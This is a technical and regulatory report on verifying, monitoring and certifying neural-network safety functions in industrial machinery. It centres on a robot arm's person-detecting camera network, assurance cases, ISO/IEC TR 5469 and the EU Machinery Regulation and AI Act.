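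The method is sound because the verifier uses the old proof only as a guide to where to split and recalculates every bound with the new weights. On average, verification was 2.4 times faster for classifiers of handwritten digits and small pictures and 3.8 times faster for the ACAS Xu networks. The largest speedup was 43-fold. The old and new networks must have the same architecture, so the method doesn't help if the developers add a layer.

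The method in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) clearly outperforms that of Ugare and colleagues when the new network violates the property, and performs equally well when the property holds. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) makes verification up to 1.9 times as fast by storing combinations of "on" and "off" units that the verifier has already ruled out. This works for several related questions about one network, but retraining can make those combinations possible again.

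Developers could also try to prove that the new network behaves like the old one. *Revisiting Differential Verification* studies such proofs for networks that developers have pruned (removed parts from) and then retrained. These proofs are useful when developers want a smaller network with the same behaviour. They are less useful when developers retrain the arm's network to detect people the old version missed, because the two versions should then differ.

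Test recordings are easier to reuse than test results. If the team kept the images from its 6 million approaches, it can run the new version on the first three images of each without anyone walking into the zone again. That makes 18 million images, which a single computer can process in about ten days at 0.05 seconds per image. The recordings must come from the same type of camera and still represent conditions in the factory. They can't be used to test the planning network, because different commands would have led to different movements and different images.

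The recordings also lose their value as a test if the developers train on them or keep trying versions until one passes. A network whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing the zero-failure test. If 20 such versions were tested and their results were independent, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one passed. The developers can avoid this by keeping some recordings unused until they have chosen a final version.

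### Learning that leaves the safety function alone

Some networks can learn from a running machine without affecting any safety evidence. *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Faroni, Spanò and colleagues, 2025) describes networks trained to predict how much a robot's safety function will slow it down. A production planner needs this figure to estimate how long a job will take when people are nearby.

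Faroni and colleagues simulated a robot and a worker moving boxes 1,000 times and recorded their positions and the robot's speed ten times a second. The safety function stopped the robot when the worker was within 1.2 m and allowed 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of normal speed at greater distances. The networks had to learn these speed limits from the recordings. Their typical error was about 2 percentage points of normal speed with exact positions, and 4 to 5 points when the worker's measured position was off by about 5 cm. The text describes the classification network as the more accurate of the two at predicting the current speed, but the published errors are lower for the other network. They also tried the method on a real packing task.

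If the prediction is wrong, a job finishes late. The safety function still slows or stops the robot according to its own rules, so it doesn't need revalidation when the prediction network changes. It would if a designer used the predictions to set the robot's maximum speed.

### Should the arm learn while it works?

A network's evidence can become invalid when conditions in the factory change, even if the network stays the same, and a network that adapted to the new conditions might miss fewer people. Learning in service would also expose the network to rare events that the test team may never have thought of staging. An event that happens to one arm every ten years happens about a hundred times a year across a thousand arms.

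The main argument for freezing the network is that test results apply only to the version tested. ISO/IEC warn that continuous improvement undermines verification because the behaviour gradually drifts from what engineers tested. If the arm's network changed every night, it would encounter at most 48 approaches between changes. Even if it detected all 48, that would support only the claim that it misses no more than one approach in 16.

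The network also needs correct labels to learn from, and nobody labels the people it misses during normal work. If it trained on its own output, it would learn to classify images of missed workers as empty floor and become more likely to miss the next one. ISO/IEC add that repeated training on common observations can steer a model away from rare but real cases. Learning during normal work could therefore make the network worse at handling the rare events that were supposed to justify that learning. If a thousand arms learned separately, each would have a different network, so their operating hours would no longer count as experience with one version.

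The case for freezing the camera network is stronger. The manufacturer can still collect images from all the arms, have people label them, retrain the network at its own site and release a tested version. The arms adapt more slowly this way, and the factory may have to slow or stop them until an update arrives. ISO/IEC distinguish such managed updates from learning by individual robots. The Machinery Regulation uses its own term, "self-evolving behaviour", whose legal scope is a separate question.

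There are several compromises between learning freely and never changing:

- **Running a new version alongside the old one.** The new version receives the same images but has no influence on the arm. A thousand arms working day and night produce 48,000 approaches a day. If the versions disagree on one approach in 10,000, engineers have about five cases a day to review. Only another sensor, such as a laser scanner, can reveal people whom both versions miss.
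- **Learning behind a fixed safeguard.** The planning network could learn in service if a shield checks every movement it proposes.
- **Adjusting a few values within limits.** ISO/IEC mention models that estimate correction factors when retraining isn't feasible. The arm could adjust the brightness of its images within a fixed range, and the developers could test the network across that whole range beforehand.

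ISO/IEC name two problems with installing a new version: knowing when an update is safe and detecting one that has failed. The arm should stand still during the update. Before it restarts, the controller can compare the stored weights with a checksum and run the network on images with known results. If either check fails, it can reload the old version.

### Monitoring for drift and deciding when to revalidate

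The factory needs to notice when the safety evidence no longer applies. ISO/IEC distinguish between data drift and concept drift. Data drift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, caused for example by winter light or a new sensor with slightly different electronics. In concept drift, the correct answer for the same input changes. Suppose a network has learned how close an operator may come to a machine, and the factory then makes the machine faster. The sensor readings look the same, but the old distance is now too short. Monitoring the readings would not reveal this, so somebody has to report changes to the machine itself.

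Drift detectors must distinguish real changes from chance variation. A daily check with a false alarm rate of 1 percent would produce three or four false alarms a year on one arm, and ten a day across a thousand arms. An alarm must therefore trigger a tolerable response, such as running the arm slowly until someone has looked at the images.

According to ISO/IEC, developers should plan for foreseeable changes in advance and write a model change protocol that sets out what to do in each case. When a change occurs, engineers first analyse its impact. They then verify the changed part and everything it affects again, and revalidate the whole system if the impact is large enough. For the arm, the protocol could include these triggers:

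| Trigger | How the factory notices | What engineers repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the network | Planned release | Miss-rate test, proofs about the network, response time |
| Stopping takes longer than 0.5 seconds | Regular measurement | Separation distance, closed-loop proofs |
| New lamps, steam or clothing | Light meter, drift detector, reports from workers | Tests in the new conditions |
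| People enter more than once every 15 minutes | Counter at the edge of the zone | Risk assessment, which now requires PL e |
| The network misses a person | Comparison with a laser scanner | Analysis of the cause, tests of similar approaches |

Siegert and colleagues suggest checking the frequency assumed in the risk assessment against counts of how often workers enter a hazard area. If people enter much less often than expected, the factory could also relax some measures.

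Across a thousand arms working day and night, a network exactly at the limit of one miss in two million approaches would miss someone about every 42 days, so a single miss doesn't prove that the network exceeds the limit. Three or more misses in 30 days would be much stronger evidence, because a network at the limit would have less than a 4 percent chance of producing that many. The protocol could require engineers to investigate every miss and to take the network out of the safety function after the third miss within 30 days.

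## When the evidence is accepted: assurance cases, standards and law

By this stage, the arm's manufacturer may have proofs about the planning network, test results for the camera network, measured stopping times and a protocol for updates. Someone still has to combine this evidence into an argument that the arm is safe enough, and someone has to accept it. Under European law, the manufacturer can sometimes do both. In other cases an outside assessor has to agree, and lawyers disagree about whether this is required for a network that has stopped learning.

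### An argument instead of a checklist

An assurance case is a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It begins with a claim, such as "the arm stops before anyone can reach it", and divides this into smaller claims until a measurement, test or proof can support each one. The writer also has to explain why the evidence supports the claim.

A checklist does not explain why the evidence supports a safety claim, because the people who wrote the standard have already worked that out. An assessor can push a test rod through a light curtain, measure the response time and tick both boxes, relying on long experience that curtains with these properties protect people. There is no such experience to support an entry like "tested on at least 100,000 images", which a developer could satisfy with images of only upright workers. In an assurance case, the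 developer would have to explain why those images support a claim about all workers, and a reviewer could object that they include no crouching workers.

Engineers can still use checklists to find some hazards that an assurance argument omits. A case that covers only the hazard of the moving arm would not mention the leaking gripper that drops its casting. The consolidated text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), known as the Machinery Regulation, lists requirements for control systems, including that no piece held by the machine may fall. An engineer working through that list would have to consider the gripper.

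### The argument for the arm, stage by stage

AMLAS, the method by Hawkins and colleagues that supplied some of the earlier requirements, divides the case for a learned component into six stages. Each stage produces documents and one part of the argument. If a stage fails, the developers go back to an earlier one. For the arm's camera network, the argument might look like this:

| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
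|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The arm stops in time if the network reports a person within 0.2 seconds and the other parts need at most 0.3 | Risk assessment, stopping times |
| 2. Requirements | Missing at most one approach in two million is good enough | Derivation from PL d, review by safety engineers |
| 3. Data | The images cover every pose, entry direction and light level in the operating domain | Data requirements, counts, label checks |
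| 4. Learning | The developers chose a suitable network, and it passes their own tests | Training records, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The finished network meets the requirements on data its developers did not use | Staged approaches, recordings |
| 6. Deployment | It works equally well on the arm's own camera and computer, and the arm stops when conditions leave the operating domain | Tests on the installed arm, light meter |

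The arm is safe only if all six claims hold, so good evidence for five can't make up for a gap in the evidence for the sixth.

The fifth step is the weakest. If the same 30 workers make all 6 million approaches, even a record without a miss may show only that the miss rate is below one in 1,000. The evidence would then fall short of the claim by a factor of 2,000, and better training records or more careful labels would not close that gap.

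A manufacturer who finds this out on paper can still change the design. If a laser scanner takes over stopping the arm, the argument no longer depends on the claim about two million approaches, and the network can go back to slowing the arm early. AMLAS helps locate such problems, but it sets no threshold for evidence, so the reviewer has to judge how much is enough.

### Technology classes and usage levels

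The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives an example of a classification scheme for deciding how much of the argument existing standards can supply. The scheme has two axes, technology class and usage level.

The technology class depends on whether anyone knows how to show that the technique has the necessary properties:

- **Class I:** developers can build and review the component under existing functional safety standards.
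- **Class II:** existing standards are not sufficient, but additional methods can achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III:** nobody knows a set of methods that would achieve it.

The usage level depends on what the AI does in or around the machine.

| Level | Use of the AI | Example for the arm |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | Network that detects people and triggers the stop |
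| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but cannot make such decisions | Network that looks for signs of a failing camera |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Generator for the stopping logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | Tool that helps to design a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Planning network whose movements can trigger a shield |
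| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Planning network inside a fixed zone, with separate limits on speed and load |

Existing standards are enough for every class at level D, but only for Class I at the other levels. At those levels, Class II needs further requirements, and according to the report, no adequate methods were known for Class III when it was published in 2024. The table allows learning during operation only at level D.

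The guarded planning network is therefore the easiest case, provided its guard is independent. If the scanner covers a zone large enough for the arm's full reach, speed and load, the network can't affect how well people are protected, which puts it at level D. If a shield instead uses the arm's current movement to calculate the required distance, a badly planned movement leads to more stops. One ISO/IEC example of level C is a change in how often a safety system has to act.

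The design tool is at level B1, because the stop function it helps to develop acts without asking anyone.

The camera network is at level A1, but its class is harder to determine. According to ISO/IEC, a single component can contain elements of different classes. The software libraries that do the arithmetic can be in Class I, while the trained network that runs on them is more likely to be in Class II or III. For the arm, the same trained weights can fall into either class, depending on how much the designer requires of the network. If it only has to detect 999 of every 1,000 people because another safeguard protects the rest, 3,000 independent approaches can show that it does, and Class II seems reasonable. If the network alone has to achieve PL d, a single manufacturer has no realistic way to show that it does, and Class III is the more accurate label.

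### Where the risk comes in

KAN (2021), a German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, insisted that manufacturers must be able to assess the risks of their own products. It considered this a challenge for learned controls that keep people away from moving parts, because designers often can't explain the controls' behaviour even afterwards. By that standard, one could object that the scheme in TR 5469 leaves out the actual risk.

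The levels in the tables do not reflect how severe the possible harm is. A network that stops a 100 kg arm and one that stops a toy-sized gripper would both be at level A1, although the arm can kill and the gripper can barely pinch a finger. The letters do not rank the possible harm either. A tool at level B1 that sets the separation distance too short can injure as many people as a network at level A1 that fails to detect them.

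In the report, ISO/IEC derive the requirements for each usage level from the risk reduction concepts of existing standards, which begin with a risk assessment. The definition of Class II also refers to the necessary risk reduction, which is much greater for the arm than for the gripper. This answers the objection for an engineer who has already determined the Performance Level, but it doesn't help someone who looks up a component in the table and mistakes the result for a safety rating. The report makes that mistake more likely by announcing an overview of the relative risk of the different combinations.

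TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers developers information but sets no requirements. Its planned successor, the technical specification TS 22440, has three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. TS 22440 was still in draft in 2025, and Siddique's critique of its annex on AI tools dates from 2026. Even a finished technical specification would not have the legal effect of a harmonised European standard.

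### What European law requires from January 2027

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive. For most machines, the manufacturer carries out the assessment, declares that the machine meets the law's health and safety requirements and attaches the CE marking. The preamble to the original text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), describes two ways to show that a machine meets these requirements. The manufacturer can follow harmonised standards whose references are published in the EU's Official Journal, in which case authorities presume that the machine complies. It can also choose another technical solution and demonstrate compliance in its technical file. An assurance case is useful for this second route, which may be the only one available when a machine uses a learned component to detect people.

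Some products need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised for this work. The regulation lists these products in two parts. According to the European Parliament, third-party assessment is compulsory for the six categories in Part A. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) explains that products in Part B need it only if the manufacturer has not fully applied harmonised standards.

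Two of the six categories in Part A concern machine learning. One is safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The other is machinery with built-in systems of this kind that are not sold separately, for which the compulsory assessment covers only those systems. The preamble justifies the strict treatment by the systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data. Neither category applies to a planning network behind an independent scanner, because the network doesn't perform a safety function. Nor do they apply to a design tool, because it never becomes part of the machine.

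The regulation also forbids a control system with self-evolving behaviour from taking the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and requires that the machine can be corrected at all times. The system must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. The arm's camera takes about 630 million images a year, and storing them all uncompressed would need roughly 580 terabytes. Storing only the network's scores and the reported positions would take much less space, but an investigator could not see what was in front of the camera when the network missed someone.

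Machines must also keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. An update that the manufacturer plans in advance, such as retraining, is not a "substantial modification", but the original risk assessment has to address it. If the factory instead retrains the network on its own initiative, and the new version misses more people so that the arm needs an additional scanner wired into its safety controller, that is a substantial modification. The factory then has to carry out a new conformity assessment for the parts it affects.

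### Does a frozen network evolve by itself?

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". The phrase could cover only systems that continue to learn in use, or it could cover any trained model that performs a safety function, including the arm's camera network, whose weights are fixed.

The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) takes the narrow view and excludes systems that have finished training. The wording supports this, since a network with fixed weights doesn't change. The preamble also exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving", and the rules on risk assessment refer to an intended evolution of the machine's behaviour during its lifecycle.

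Intertek's *Self evolving behaviour in machinery* argues that models with fixed parameters may count as self-evolving if training has enabled them to respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek is a testing company and would gain business from this broad reading. The law firm Gowling WLG also takes a broad view and expects certification to be compulsory for any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions.

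The text also supports the broad reading. The preamble's exemption has a second condition, that the software is "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", but the arm's network was trained, not programmed, to recognise a crouching worker. Two of the reasons for compulsory assessment, opacity and dependence on data, also apply as much to a frozen network as to one that is still learning.

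The requirements for control systems provide a further argument. They prohibit a machine from changing its own settings or rules, including while it learns, if the changes could lead to a hazardous situation. This rules out most ways a person detector could learn in use. On the narrow reading, the two categories would therefore apply mainly to systems that the same regulation almost forbids. They could still cover a detector that adjusts itself within limits that the manufacturer has shown to be safe.

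The wording favours the narrow reading, although the purpose favours the broad one. How much the choice of reading matters for the arm depends on who sells the camera, because Part B separately lists "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons".

| | Camera sold as a separate safety component | Camera system built into the arm by its manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow reading | Part B: notified body, unless the manufacturer fully applies harmonised standards | No listed category: the manufacturer assesses the arm itself |
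| Broad reading | Part A: notified body in every case | Part A: notified body for the learned system |

For a camera sold separately, the narrow reading currently does little to avoid third-party assessment. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), the Commission was asked about Part B products whose harmonised standards are late, and replied that their manufacturers could not legally avoid third-party assessment. The Commission had already requested standards that cover AI-powered safety features, with a deadline of January 2026 for the most urgent work. But the representative of the European standards organisations knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI.

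The dispute matters most for a manufacturer that develops its own camera system and builds it into the arm. On the narrow reading, no outside body has to examine the network, even if a worker's life depends on it.

Official guidance has not settled the question. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group endorsed four chapters of the official guide on 5 November 2026, including one on protection against tampering and parts of the rules for control systems. In October, the editorial group had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions. The official guide will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

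Until it does, a manufacturer that wrongly follows the broad reading pays for an assessment it didn't need. If it wrongly follows the narrow reading, it sells arms without the compulsory assessment, and authorities can order it to withdraw them.

### Moving machinery within the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets its own requirements for high-risk systems on matters such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The act lists product laws in two sections. For products covered by a law in Section A, the high-risk requirements apply directly, alongside the product law. For products covered by a law in Section B, most of the act doesn't apply, and the product law has to contain corresponding requirements.

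*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery from Section A to Section B. It requires the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers from Parliament and the member states. These rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements, including those on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, and must apply by 2 August 2028.

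The main argument for the move is that two overlapping laws would have covered the same camera. At the expert group's meeting in April 2025, Ireland asked whether a manufacturer would need one notified body for the machine and another for the AI, and the Commission had no definite answer. Now only the machinery rules govern the assessment. Rules written by machinery specialists can also be more specific than a law that covers medical devices and toys as well. For the arm, a requirement to detect crouching workers would be more useful than a general requirement for accuracy.

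The European Trade Union Confederation opposes the move in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, published in Social Europe. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake, leaving no record of the cause. The confederation argues that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, that the move leaves a gap until 2028, and that nobody yet knows how fully the machinery rules will restore the safeguards.

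The gap would exist even if machinery had stayed in Section A. The same regulation postponed the AI Act's requirements for all high-risk products of this type by a year, to 2 August 2028, so they would not have reached the arm before then. The Machinery Regulation's own rules on self-evolving behaviour, including the one on recording decisions, apply from January 2027, although on the narrow reading they would not cover a frozen network in the forklift.

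The confederation's concern about what happens after that date is more convincing. Under Section A, the requirements would have applied automatically, but now they depend on the Commission adopting complete delegated acts on time. If the acts are late, machinery will have no equivalent rules, even though the law sets a deadline.

Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* mentions plans for a separate request for standards on AI in machinery. The confederation objects that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one. The objection is fair because the Machinery Regulation has few AI requirements for such standards to cover until the delegated acts apply.

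The dispute about self-evolving behaviour also affects the new rules. An AI system in a machine is high-risk only if it is a safety component of a product, or is itself the product, and that product requires third-party assessment. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would keep a product in the high-risk group even if its manufacturer uses harmonised standards to avoid a notified body. A camera sold separately would therefore be high-risk on either reading, but the same camera system built into the arm would be high-risk only on the broad one. On the narrow reading, the built-in system could avoid both the notified body in 2027 and the new requirements in 2028.

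The confederation also fears a narrower definition of "safety component". The amended definition covers AI intended to prevent or reduce risks to people, and AI whose failure endangers them. The forklift's emergency brake and the arm's camera network both qualify. A network that only speeds up production does not, unless its failure could injure someone.

### Outside the European Union

Other countries use many of the same technical standards but impose different legal duties. India adopted TR 5469 unchanged as a national standard in June 2024, so Indian manufacturers have the same classification scheme without the European rules on notified bodies. The UK government consulted in 2025 on how to respond to the Machinery Regulation and whether Great Britain should continue to recognise CE-marked machinery, and published its response in February 2026. British manufacturers that sell in the EU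 must follow the European rules regardless. In the United States, federal workplace law places the duty to guard machines mainly on employers, and there is no general equivalent of the CE marking for machinery. A factory there could install the arm without a notified body's certificate but would still be responsible for protecting its workers.

### What a certificate would cover

There is little public evidence that any learned protective device is certified to detect people. At the April 2025 meeting, the standards organisations' representative remarked that AI-based safety systems do not seem to be used in many machines. No one in the discussion mentioned a certified learned device or a Performance Level for one. This was only a passing remark, so such a device may exist, and manufacturers may have introduced some since. Buyers therefore have to read each certificate closely.

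A label such as "PL d" on an intelligent camera can be correct without showing how often the camera's network misses a crouching worker. The label may apply only to the electronics, which have a calculable failure rate, or to the software libraries that fall into Class I. It may also apply only to a conventional function, such as stopping for any object in a zone, while the network just sorts the objects for production statistics.

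The conditions of use matter as much as the level. At the same meeting, the trade unions' research institute pointed out that some protective devices, whether or not they contain AI, work only if people wear special detectable clothing. A certificate based on that condition doesn't cover a visitor in an ordinary jacket. For the arm, the conditions would include the camera's height and a light level between 200 and 20,000 lux.

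To support the arm's safety function, a certificate would have to state the version of the network, the conditions in which it works, the response time of 0.2 seconds and the limit of one missed approach in two million. It would also have to cite the tests behind that limit. If the certificate covered only the camera, the machine builder would still have to assess the arm's stopping time, the size of the zone and the reset button. According to the preamble, building a certified component into a machine is not in itself a reason for a notified body to certify the machine again.

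Type-examination certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire, even after the directive is replaced, so a buyer in 2027 may be offered a device that nobody has assessed against the new requirements. The date on the certificate is also worth comparing with the network's version history. If the manufacturer has retrained the network since that date, the certificate is based on tests of a different network.
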